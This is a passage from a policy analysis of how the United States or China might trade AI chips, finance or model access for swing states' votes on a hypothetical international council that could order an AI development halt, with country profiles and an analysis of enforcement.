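Kazakhstan would probably try to abstain. Governments have held one recorded vote on an international body that assesses AI, and almost none sided with Washington.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. If they had all voted against, the Assembly would still have approved the members by 117 to 74.

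The United States had requested the recorded vote. Its delegate first described the agencies that help export American AI, and mentioned World Bank funds, export financing and technical help for "priority markets". The delegate then objected to the panel and urged others to vote no, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). The delegate also promised to export AI to "countries that share our commitment to freedom and innovation".

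The delegate therefore described an offer and asked for votes in the same speech, but did not link the two. Only Paraguay voted as asked. The offer was too general to give any government reason to think its share depended on this vote, so *q* was close to zero.

American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and South Africa were not among the four dissenters, so each of them either voted yes or did not vote. All seven belong to the Group of 77, whose spokesperson supported the list of panel members and regretted that anyone had called a vote. But two of the dissenters, Paraguay and Tunisia, also belong to the group, so its statements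 do not bind its members.

The 72 absences are hard to interpret. Some small missions may have missed a short afternoon meeting, and others may have wanted to avoid offending either side. A state can also lose its vote by falling two years behind on its UN dues. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to fall below that limit. A great power could gain a friendly vote by helping a poor state pay its dues, which would cost far less than a data center.

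### Why it says little about a vote on a halt

Governments gave up almost nothing by voting for the panel, because it can only advise and the vote put no limits on anyone's companies. But a capability finding that triggered a halt could cost some of the same governments billions of dollars.

Some governments also had little reason to vote against the whole list because it included their own nationals. *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*, from the United Nations in India, lists experts from India, Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and the Philippines, among others. Mexico's delegate spent much of a short speech praising the Mexican member.

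The supporters also wanted different things. The Group of 77 asked for technology transfer, affordable finance and access to data. China said that no single technological model or governance concept should become the standard. Mexico hoped that the UN's separate dialogue among governments would lead to safety standards. These governments could agree on a list of scientists and still disagree about a halt, which many developing countries might see as another way of shutting them out of AI.

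The United States objected to UN regulation of AI and called the selection process opaque. Ukraine supported the panel but had doubts about the Russian expert. The dissenters' reasons had little to do with whether AI is dangerous. A government that had sold its vote on a finding about AI capabilities could give a similar procedural reason.

Positions can also change quickly. No state called for a vote when the UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, but less than six months later the United States was campaigning against it.

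### Four tests for a swing voter

A state is more likely to be open to an offer of compute if it meets four conditions:

- **It has no settled bloc.** Its government decides for itself and does not reliably vote with Washington, Beijing or a group such as the European Union.
- **It needs compute that it cannot supply alone.** It must also have the electricity and customers to use what it gets.
- **A payer can withhold something it wants.** A chip license, a loan or a team of engineers would do, but a free model would not.
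- **It has no frontier developer at home.** A government whose own companies train the most advanced models would lose too much, or gain too much, from a halt for a modest payment to matter.

A state can easily meet the condition on need without meeting the one on withholding, as Kenya does where chip licenses are concerned.

### An illustration with 35 seats

As an illustration, suppose a capability council had the same members as the IAEA's Board of Governors, which voted on Iran. Nobody has proposed this, but the Board is a real set of states that judges technical evidence.

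The outgoing Board designates 13 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's General Conference elects the other 22. The IAEA (2025) announced 11 of the elected members, including Saudi Arabia, Chile and the Philippines. Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) lists the 11 that joined them in September 2026, including Brazil and Malaysia. The illustration assumes that the designated seats go to the usual members: the five nuclear powers with permanent Security Council seats, plus Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands and South Africa.

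| Membership | Seats | States |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | 12 | Argentina, Australia, Chile, Germany, Greece, India, Japan, Netherlands, Philippines, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| WAICO only | 4 | Brazil, China, Russia, South Africa |
| Both | 0 | |
| Neither, or unconfirmed | 19 | Angola, Belgium, Canada, France, Honduras, Jordan, Kuwait, Lithuania, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Niger, Nigeria, Peru, Portugal, Romania, Saudi Arabia, Slovakia, Togo |

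The last row could shrink by up to two states. The National named 21 Pax Silica members in June, and Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) adds Chile and Panama, which were due to sign that week. ITIF counted 25 members in August, two more than these sources name, so at most two of the 19 could belong. Lithuania, whose government has published the declaration, is probably one of them.

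WAICO's membership is harder to determine. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) names six founders and counts ten African and twelve Asian states without naming them. If Angola, Jordan, Malaysia, Niger, Nigeria and Togo were all members, WAICO would have ten seats.

If all 35 members vote, a simple majority is 18 and two thirds is 24. If a finding needs 24 votes, any 12 members can block it. Older groupings also matter, so the next table includes the European Union and the Group of 77. Several states belong to more than one group.

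| Group | Seats | Short of 18 | Short of 24 | Short of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| WAICO | 4 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| European Union | 10 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Group of 77 and China | 17 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

Pax Silica's 12 seats are exactly enough for Washington to block a finding under a two-thirds rule without offering any state an incentive, but the coalition has never voted as a bloc, and four of the 12 are EU members. If those four supported a finding that Washington opposed, the other eight would all have to vote together, which they did not do in February, and would need four more votes to block it.

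Beijing would have to win over more states. If Russia, Brazil and South Africa all voted with it, it would have four votes and need eight more to block. It might do better to appeal to the Group of 77, which together with China has almost half the seats.

The treatment of abstentions would matter as much as the number of seats. If the IAEA Board's 2005 finding against Iran had required two thirds of all 35 members, its 22 votes in favor would have fallen two short, and the 12 abstainers would have blocked it without voting against it. Abstaining is easier to explain than voting no, so a buyer who wanted to stop a finding would prefer a threshold based on total membership.

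Seat allocation would also be open to bargaining. States have argued since before the IAEA existed about how many seats each region should have and how a state should qualify for one (Mayhew 2026, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). Twelve IAEA members belong to no regional group and so cannot sit on the Board. Supplier states could offer help with a seat long before any vote on AI.

### Applying the tests to the 35 seats

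The United States, China and Russia are not for sale. The ten EU members usually coordinate their positions at the UN, and Cyprus spoke for all of them in February. Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom can buy American chips freely and pay for them. That leaves 17 possible swing voters, and they differ in what would interest them:

- Brazil, Jordan, Kuwait, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia need American licenses for advanced chips.
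- Angola, Argentina, Chile, Honduras, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and South Africa generally do not, so a payer would have to offer financing, investment or technical help.
- Niger and Togo have so little spare electricity that large numbers of chips would be of little use to them.

If Washington had eight votes and wanted to block a finding under the two-thirds rule, it could try to get the other four from the five states that need licenses. The attempt would fail if two of the five refused. Washington would also have to threaten three governments whose license applications BIS presumes it will approve.

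Five of the seven states profiled below sit on this imaginary council. The other two, Indonesia and Kenya, are plausible candidates for a future term, since elected seats rotate.

### India

India's cabinet approved a national AI program in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion. By the end of 2025, the government was offering researchers and start-ups subsidized access to about 38,000 processors, roughly one for every 38,000 people. The United States has agreed to let Qatar, which has about three million people, receive up to 300,000 processors.

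India signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. It also signed the milder statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from the 2025 Paris summit, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada. India's own summit in New Delhi in February 2026 put more weight on access. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* cites that summit's declaration as evidence of demand for AI skills in developing countries.

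India signed the Pax Silica declaration during that summit. An expert quoted in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) saw this as a chance for New Delhi to help shape the global AI order. India signed eight days after the vote on the UN panel, in which it had not joined Washington, so Washington evidently did not make the vote a condition of membership.

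Most Indian buyers don't need a US license for AI chips, so Washington can't gain leverage over India by withholding one. It could offer joint investment in data centers, or promise to exempt India if it ever brings back worldwide licensing. The exemption would be valuable because the Diffusion Rule put India in the middle tier. Either offer would be less persuasive than the US-India civil nuclear deal was.

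China is badly placed to offer India AI. After a deadly border clash in 2020, India banned many Chinese apps and restricted Chinese investment, and it would not want Chinese chips in government data centers. China could make a more useful offer of rare earth magnets, which Indian carmakers ran short of in 2025 because of Chinese export controls.

Indian politics would limit both offers. The uproar over Ambassador Mulford's remarks showed how politically damaging it is for the government to appear to vote on another country's instructions. An Indian government might accept a softer text and better terms on trade, but it would want to present the vote as its own decision.

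### Brazil

In 2024 Brazil announced an AI plan worth 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, to run until 2028. The plan included a supercomputer meant to be among the five most powerful in the world. Brazilian companies now need an American license to import the chips for such a machine.

Brazil has signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, and it was a founding member of WAICO. It also hosted the 2025 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, whose leaders called for the UN to be at the center of AI governance. So it would be more willing than Washington to accept that an international body can make findings about AI capabilities, though it might not want a halt.

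Washington's obvious offer is to approve the license for Brazil's supercomputer. Recent history suggests a threat would work badly. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Brazil's Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September anyway, and in November Washington lifted the extra tariff on coffee, beef and other foods. Judges are harder to influence than diplomats, but the dispute also made resisting American pressure politically rewarding in Brazil.

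Beijing can offer a larger role in WAICO, places on its training programs and access to the planned BRICS center for AI applications. Chinese companies could also be customers for Brazilian data centers. TikTok, owned by China's ByteDance, announced a large data center in the northeastern state of Ceará in 2025. Under the November rule, a project like that would need a license for American chips unless it fell under the exemption for systems that only recommend content. Washington can therefore obstruct part of what Beijing might offer, but doing so would also obstruct an investment in Brazil.

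Brazil's next presidential term begins in January 2027, and a change of policy toward Washington could matter more than any number of chips.

### Indonesia

Indonesia has about 280 million people and has relied on foreign companies for most of its AI infrastructure. In 2024 Microsoft promised to invest $1.7 billion there over four years, and the telecoms company Indosat planned a $200 million AI center with Nvidia. Under the November rule, Microsoft can keep importing chips without a license, while an Indonesian-owned operator like Indosat must apply for one.

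Indonesia signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, joined BRICS in January 2025, and belongs to WAICO. It has not joined Pax Silica, but Bean notes that the second phase of the coalition's Panama shipping project would cover Indonesia. The project would also track AI goods in real time, which could help enforce American export controls.

Washington can already offer licenses and faster shipping. It could tie easier licensing to Indonesian cooperation against diversion, which BIS counts in an applicant's favor, and a vote might then become an unspoken part of the deal. Bean finds few tangible results from Pax Silica so far and says it will lose ground to China and Russia if partners see no clear benefits.

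China's influence in Indonesia comes mainly from outside AI. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, and Chinese companies own most of the smelters that process it. Beijing could offer investment in new plants, along with training and a place in the center it has promised to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

Indonesian governments describe their foreign policy as "free and active", and joining BRICS while courting American investors is consistent with that. Jakarta would probably accept offers from both powers for as long as possible. A small offer would be enough to secure an abstention, but a firm "yes" or "no" would require a much larger one.

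### Malaysia

Malaysia has plenty of data centers, but foreign companies own much of the capacity, and some have rented it to Chinese customers. The government opened a National AI Office in December 2024 and wants more of the computing power for Malaysian firms and public services.

The country did not sign the Bletchley Declaration or the Paris statement, and its 2024 AI guidelines are voluntary. It has no well-known position on the dangers of the most advanced models. That makes it the kind of vote seller Eldar worried about.

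Washington's leverage is tied to the February 2027 deadline for operators with large Chinese customers. If a council were due to vote that winter, American diplomats would be seeking votes while Malaysian officials were asking for licenses.

Better monitoring could weaken this lever. In June 2026 G42 proposed a system that continuously tracks the location and use of American chips, and pitched it as a model for other countries, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. If it worked in Malaysia, approving a license would carry less security risk. More sales would then be worth approving whatever Malaysia did, so *q* would fall.

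Beijing could offer Malaysia Huawei chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI processors by 2026, but her office withdrew the statement within days. BIS had just warned that using those chips anywhere might break American export rules. A state that accepts Chinese chips may therefore have to give up some American ones, which makes the Chinese offer less valuable. China could also offer customers for Malaysian data centers, but that offer now depends on American licenses.

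### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has land, energy and money, but it mainly lacks chips. In November 2025, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for up to 600,000 chips over three years. The United States approved up to 35,000 that month, about 6 percent of that number. Washington could offer approvals for the rest over several years.

Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration but has not joined Pax Silica or signed the AI Opportunity Statement. In January 2026, Helberg said he had held first talks with Riyadh about Pax Silica and that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had their own substantial AI agreement, according to Gulf News' *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*. Bahrain, Qatar and the Emirates were the only Gulf states to sign the AI Opportunity Statement in June.

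Saudi Arabia would need little persuading to vote against a finding, because a government investing in data centers on this scale has its own reasons to oppose a halt. To win a vote in favor, Washington would have to make up for the lost business, perhaps by promising that Saudi data centers could keep running existing models and that Humain would be first in line for the chips a halt freed up.

Beijing has less to offer Saudi Arabia in AI. Because of Humain's pledge on Huawei, accepting Chinese chips would put its American chips at risk. But China buys more Saudi oil than any other country, and Riyadh would consider that before casting a vote Beijing strongly opposed.

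The main limit on what the United States could offer for a vote is that it also wants other things from the same states. An official with one chip export license to offer would probably use it to get concessions on investment or defense, as in the earlier Gulf deals, unless the vote were close.

### Kenya

Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 lists local data, computing infrastructure and skills among its priorities. Its largest project began in May 2024, when two foreign companies, Microsoft and G42, announced a $1 billion investment that included a geothermal-powered data center. The data center would start at 100 megawatts, with plans to reach a gigawatt. At full size, it would use the equivalent of more than two fifths of Kenya's 2025 peak electricity demand, which was about 2.3 gigawatts.

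Kenya has taken more interest in AI safety than most countries with similar incomes. It signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Paris statement, and in 2024 it was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes. Its officials would know more about how developers test models than those of many other council members. That makes Kenya more likely to vote on the evidence, and makes *u* larger. Kenya has also joined WAICO.

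Washington could offer loans and guarantees from the agencies its delegate listed in February, or name Kenya as one of its "priority markets". It could also expand the training that Pax Silica runs with Stanford University, as Bean recommends for developing countries in general. Each offer would require money from an American budget or a company willing to be patient. Washington cannot promise the data center, because that project depends on Microsoft, G42 and Kenya's grid.

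Beijing can offer training, engineers and debt relief. In 2025 Kenya converted its dollar loans for a Chinese-built railway into Chinese currency, which its treasury expected to save about $215 million a year. Each year's saving would be more than four times the expected payment in the worked example on chips. For a heavily indebted government, better loan terms would be a stronger offer than processors it would struggle to power.

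### South Africa

Cassava Technologies, an African company, planned to install 3,000 Nvidia processors in South Africa in 2025 and about 12,000 more across the continent over the following years. The total would be the region's largest supply of such processors, but less than half of what Washington approved for Humain alone. The main constraints on South African companies are money and a power system that suffered years of blackouts.

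When South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025, it put AI on the agenda, with a focus on African access. It belongs to BRICS and WAICO, and one of its scientists sits on the UN panel. The government generally wants the UN to have a larger role, so it might support a council's authority but oppose any rule that kept African countries behind.

Washington could offer finance, but relations would have to improve first. The United States cut aid to South Africa in February 2025, boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November and left South Africa out of its own G20 meetings in 2026. Ending this treatment might be worth more to Pretoria than a data center, but an American president would find it hard to do without angering supporters who wanted the break.

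China is South Africa's largest trading partner and can offer training, models and a role in the center it has promised to the African Union. In June 2025 it also promised duty-free entry for goods from the 53 African states with which it has diplomatic relations, leaving out only Eswatini, which recognizes Taiwan. The offer tied an economic benefit to a diplomatic position, though the 53 states had taken that position long before. South Africa shares the benefit with 52 other states, so it has no reason to vote with China on AI in return unless Beijing threatens to withdraw it.

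South Africa is probably the hardest of the seven for Washington to win over. It needs little inducement to vote with Beijing on access, but Beijing would have to work harder to get its vote for a halt.

### Needs and offers compared

In the table, "exists" marks an offer that a government or company has announced, or a power that officials already hold. "Inferred" marks an offer they could make but have not. Every link between these offers and a vote on AI capability is inferred.

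| State | Need | American offer | Chinese offer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | More public compute | Pax Silica membership (exists); exemption from any future worldwide licensing (inferred) | Secure supply of rare earth magnets (inferred) | Fear of looking as if it votes to order |
| Brazil | Chips for a national supercomputer | Case-by-case licenses (exists); approval timed to a vote (inferred) | WAICO role and BRICS center (exists); chips (inferred) | Resentment of American pressure; few Chinese chips to spare |
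| Indonesia | Compute for Indonesian-owned firms | Case-by-case licenses and planned shipping project (exists); easier licensing (inferred) | Regional center and training (exists); nickel investment (inferred) | Preference for staying uncommitted |
| Malaysia | Compute that Malaysians own | Licenses for operators with Chinese customers (exists) | Customers for data centers (exists); Huawei chips (inferred) | American rules restrict both Chinese offers |
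| Saudi Arabia | Hundreds of thousands of chips | First 35,000 chips (exists); much larger approvals (inferred) | Oil purchases (exists); Huawei chips (inferred) | Washington wants other things more; Humain's pledge on Huawei |
| Kenya | Electricity, finance and skills | Export finance (exists); priority status and training (inferred) | Training and easier railway loans (exists); further debt relief (inferred) | Too little power for large data centers |
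| South Africa | Finance and reliable electricity | Export finance (exists); better diplomatic treatment (inferred) | Training and duty-free trade (exists); engineers (inferred) | Poor relations with Washington; Chinese benefits go to nearly all of Africa |

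## Whether a bargain over chips and votes would hold

Every offer marked "inferred" in the table above would be a promise that no court would enforce. If Brazil voted as Washington asked and the license for its supercomputer never came, Brazil would have no legal remedy, and neither would Washington if it issued the license first and Brazil then abstained.

### Who moves first

A state casts its vote in seconds and can't withdraw it, but chips take months or years to arrive. Under the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, the Council would have 30 days to approve an emergency limit, which is long enough for BIS to issue a license but not for a supplier to fill a large order. So the state would nearly always vote before it received most of its payment, as India did.

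An American government that kept its word could still fail to deliver chips on time. Delivery to the Gulf has been slow. The Emirati framework of May 2025 took 14 months to reach the Federal Register, EnterpriseAM notes. Eleven months after announcing plans for 600,000 chips, the Saudi company Humain was planning a first program of about 27,000, with large deployments from mid-2027, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026). A license also doesn't guarantee prompt delivery. Dada writes in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that supply is so tight that chips go first to American buyers with confirmed orders.

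The payer can reduce the state's risk by delivering in two parts. Suppose it sends 10,000 of the 35,000 chips in the earlier worked example before the vote and promises the other 25,000 afterwards. If the whole allotment is worth $200 million more to the state than its next best alternative, the state receives about $57 million of that before the vote and must wait for the other $143 million. But after the vote, the payer is tempted to withhold the remaining chips. If the whole allotment has a net cost to the payer of $60 million in security risk and domestic opposition, withholding them saves it about $43 million. It will deliver only if its reputation for keeping such promises is worth more than that.

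A reputation for keeping promises matters more if there will be other votes to buy. A conditional halt would probably require several, because the council would have to vote to impose, extend and lift it. A buyer could spread the chips over these votes, and either side could stop if the other cheated. This works less well near the end of an elected member's two-year term, when the member will soon have no votes left to sell. Secrecy also weakens the effect of reputation, since other governments can't respond to a broken promise they don't know about.

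### What a payer can see

With a recorded vote, the country supplying the chips knows how each state voted, as Congress knew how India voted on Iran. But the record doesn't cover negotiations over the text, so a government could spend weeks weakening a finding and then vote for it as agreed. The supplier would have to learn about this from its own diplomats.

A secret ballot shows only the totals. The UN General Assembly elects members of the Security Council this way, and candidates often get fewer votes than governments promised them. Australia lost its 1996 bid partly for this reason. Suppose Washington needs 12 votes to block a finding and already has eight. It gives chips to four more states in return for their votes, but then counts only 11 votes against the finding. One of the 12 has defected, and Washington can't tell whether it was an ally or one of the four states that got chips.

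When the payer can't see how each state voted, it can pay only for the result, which makes votes much more expensive. Take the state from the earlier example, which would lose $400 million from a halt and has a one in ten chance of casting the decisive vote. If the payer can see the vote, it needs to offer a bit more than $40 million, plus something for the damage to the state's reputation. If it can see only the result, it has to offer more than $400 million, because the state's vote affects both the payment and the loss only when it is decisive. Dal Bó's nearly free method of capturing a committee also fails, because the payer can't tell which members voted as asked.

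A secret ballot would let a state sell the same vote to both sides, but it can also help a payer. Japan repeatedly asked for secret ballots at the Whaling Commission, and opponents of whaling voted the idea down. Small states that supported Japan risked boycotts and criticism from other governments, and a secret ballot would have protected them. Secrecy lowers *r*, the reputational cost of selling a vote, and makes threats as hard to enforce as promises. A payer might therefore prefer a secret ballot if it trusts the states it has paid and fears its rival's pressure on them.

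When a body decides by consensus rather than by vote, any member can block a decision by objecting. A state offering chips to prevent a finding therefore needs only one member to object, and will know at once whether that member did. If it wants a finding adopted, it has to keep every member from objecting. It can easily check that they stayed silent, but silence commits them to very little, as Washington's later campaign against the UN's scientific panel showed.

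### What a supplier can take back

Installed chips are the hardest thing to take back. Nvidia has software that can indicate which country some of its chips are in, but it can't disable them, according to Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Washington could try to stop companies from servicing the chips. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from taking part in a transaction involving a controlled chip once they know of an export violation connected with it, as Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains, but voting against Washington's wishes does not violate any export rule.

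The location of the chips also matters, because Washington has direct legal authority over chips in the United States that it lacks over chips in Abu Dhabi. G42's cloud company, Core42, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased space in Minneapolis.

A government trading chips for votes can withhold pending orders and later generations of chips more easily than it can take back chips already delivered. Future orders matter far more to Humain, for example, than the chips it has. The government can more easily hold a state to its promise if that state is building in phases than if it has already bought all it needs.

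Rented compute is even easier to cut off, because cloud companies already measure each customer's usage and could revoke access in real time, as Tang and Tran point out. But the government needs legal authority to make them revoke it. Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security has that authority is disputed, and the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle the question, has passed only the House of Representatives.

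The threat of losing access also changes what customers buy. Tang and Tran expect some of them to prefer their own hardware because it is less exposed to changes in policy. They argue that each new condition on chips for China may shorten how long American companies have influence there. The same could happen with a country that holds a swing vote. If the government seeking its vote relied on rented compute to enforce the bargain, that country would have good reason to spend the next few years finding a replacement.

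### Location checks in US law

In early December 2026 American law did not require AI chips to report their location, but Congress was close to requiring it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate then included it in its version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep the act in the final package, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

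The bill as introduced in the US Congress gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. If the final text keeps that period and the president signs it at the end of December, the requirement would be due around the end of June 2027. Eastland describes a looser version, in which either location tracking or inventory monitoring would be enough. A 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee would also require license holders to report chips that someone had moved, diverted or tampered with.

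The checks would not let Washington switch anything off. The bill states that it does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group. Tang and Tran estimate that early versions of the technology could locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, which would distinguish Malaysia from northern China but not from Singapore.

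Before any law requires it, Nvidia will make neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States run its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

In a bargain over votes, these checks would show the state providing the chips whether the recipient had passed them on. They would help it punish a broken promise only by giving it better grounds to refuse the next order.

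### The Fable cutoff

The US government can quickly cut off access to a model that runs on a company's own servers. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, four days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone that day.

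Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials were worried about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, and argues that the method revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

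The order hurt allies. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including France, Japan and India, had been using Mythos 5 to look for weaknesses in power, water, health and telecoms systems. Group of Seven leaders met in France three days after the order and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give some countries or companies access, but they reached no agreement. Washington also rejected one request for a bilateral exemption.

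France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI as insurance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared the concern, which matters more here than Macron's reaction because India, unlike France, is a plausible swing voter.

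The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that European researchers disagreed about how to respond. Some wanted Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts, tied to investment in data centers and backed by trade threats. Dada similarly proposes that countries with some control over the AI supply chain bargain together, offering American companies good sites for data centers in return for guaranteed access. But a contract with a company would not have prevented the June cutoff, because the company had to obey the order, so the guarantee would have to come from the US government.

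About three weeks after the order, Washington lifted most of the restrictions. Anthropic had added safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. Some American organizations got Mythos back first. The accounts attribute the easing to talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, not to pressure from allies.

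In May, users of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, used the top American and Chinese laboratories' systems about equally. In June American use rose by two thirds and Chinese use tripled, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. That would raise the Chinese share of the two from half to about 64 percent. The order may not be the only cause, since Chinese models are also much cheaper and a strong new one came out in June. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June, so part of the decline probably came before the order.

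The episode is an imperfect test, because Washington was not punishing anyone for a vote and asked its allies for nothing. But it does support the earlier assumption that a government values a service less when a supplier can cut it off. The governments that lost access started looking for guarantees and substitutes within a week, and three weeks later the European Commission still complained that outsiders decide on access to frontier AI through opaque processes (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*). Anyone who wanted to reward a vote with hosted models would have to offer more than before June.

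### How a halt would change the value of the payment

A halt would leave existing models running, but some of the chips that a state received for its vote would lose their best-paid use, and chips that developers no longer needed would lower the price of renting compute. However, companies that could no longer expect a better model next year might use their current models more.

Suppose a state pays $1 billion for 35,000 chips and expects to get $1.2 billion of use from them. It has no other good use for the money, so its surplus is $200 million. Suppose also that chips moved from frontier training to running existing models earn half as much, and that nothing else changes. The one-half figure and the shares in the table are assumptions.

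| Share of expected use that is frontier training | Surplus without a halt | Surplus with a halt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $200 million |
| One quarter | $200 million | $50 million |
| One half | $200 million | −$100 million |
| Three quarters | $200 million | −$250 million |

If the payer wants a vote against the finding and succeeds, the state gets the full $200 million in every row. If the payer wants a vote in favor and succeeds, the value of its payment depends on what the chips are for. Once frontier training makes up more than a third of their expected use, the chips are worth less than their price, so a state that had not yet bought them would not do so, and the promise would be worth nothing.

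A state that already had the chips would be $300 million worse off with a halt (third row), which is a reason to vote "no" whatever anyone offers. If its vote had a one in ten chance of being decisive, the expected loss would be $30 million, which would cancel more than half of the $50 million expected payment in the earlier worked example.

A state that received chips for training in return for a "no" vote has its own reasons to vote that way again, even in a secret ballot, so the state that supplied them has little need to monitor its votes. Chips can have this effect without a bargain, and the Gulf approvals probably already do.

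Anyone offering chips for votes in favor would do better to approach states in the first row. A government that wants chips to run health or tax services would lose little from a halt, and might gain if chips became cheaper. It also would not need new American models, because strong open-weight models now run on hardware that the user owns, from laptops to company server rooms, as the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes. Kenya or Indonesia could therefore be a better partner than Malaysia, whose data centers depend on large foreign customers.

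Shares in AI companies could matter more than chips. Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. The sizes of the holdings are not public, though EnterpriseAM notes that no Gulf investor owns 5 percent of Anthropic, the share that would force disclosure. Investors expect Anthropic to be worth at least $1.5 trillion when it goes public. At $1.5 trillion, a hypothetical 1 percent stake would be worth $15 billion. If a halt cut Anthropic's value by a fifth, the holder would lose $3 billion, 15 times the surplus on the 35,000 chips.

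A halt might not cut Anthropic's value by that much. The company would save what it spends on training its largest models, and rivals could not overtake it with a better one. But investors are paying for the growth they expect from future models, and cheap open-weight models would remain on the market, so its value is more likely to fall than rise. A payer could therefore offer a state's fund a place in a funding round to win a vote against a finding, but the same offer would be self-defeating as payment for a vote in favor, since the resulting halt would probably make the stake worth less.

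### Congress and changes of administration

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate Nvidia and chip exports (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Committees with subpoena power could uncover a promise that both governments had kept quiet. That risk raises *r* for the state selling its vote and makes American officials more reluctant to put anything in writing.

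The defense package also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equally powerful chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Most swing-voting countries are not on that list, but the act would also expand congressional oversight of advanced chip exports (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The White House had not endorsed the act by mid-November. Hancock reports that Gulf governments worry less about a direct block than about slower export approvals. A state waiting for the second half of what it was promised would have the same worry.

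President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Chips promised for a vote in 2028 could easily be due under a successor who had never agreed to the deal and might not know of it. The Diffusion Rule lasted only four months into a new administration. Policy can also change within a term. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* reports that European leaders fear any part of American policy could change in a deal with China. If Washington and Beijing settled the terms of a halt between themselves, neither would have much reason to finish delivering what they had promised smaller states for their votes.

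China's government is less likely to change, but its 2026 pledges run until 2031 and an elected council member serves for two years. Beijing could therefore lose interest in a state before delivering everything it had pledged.

### Smuggling, war and payments from both sides

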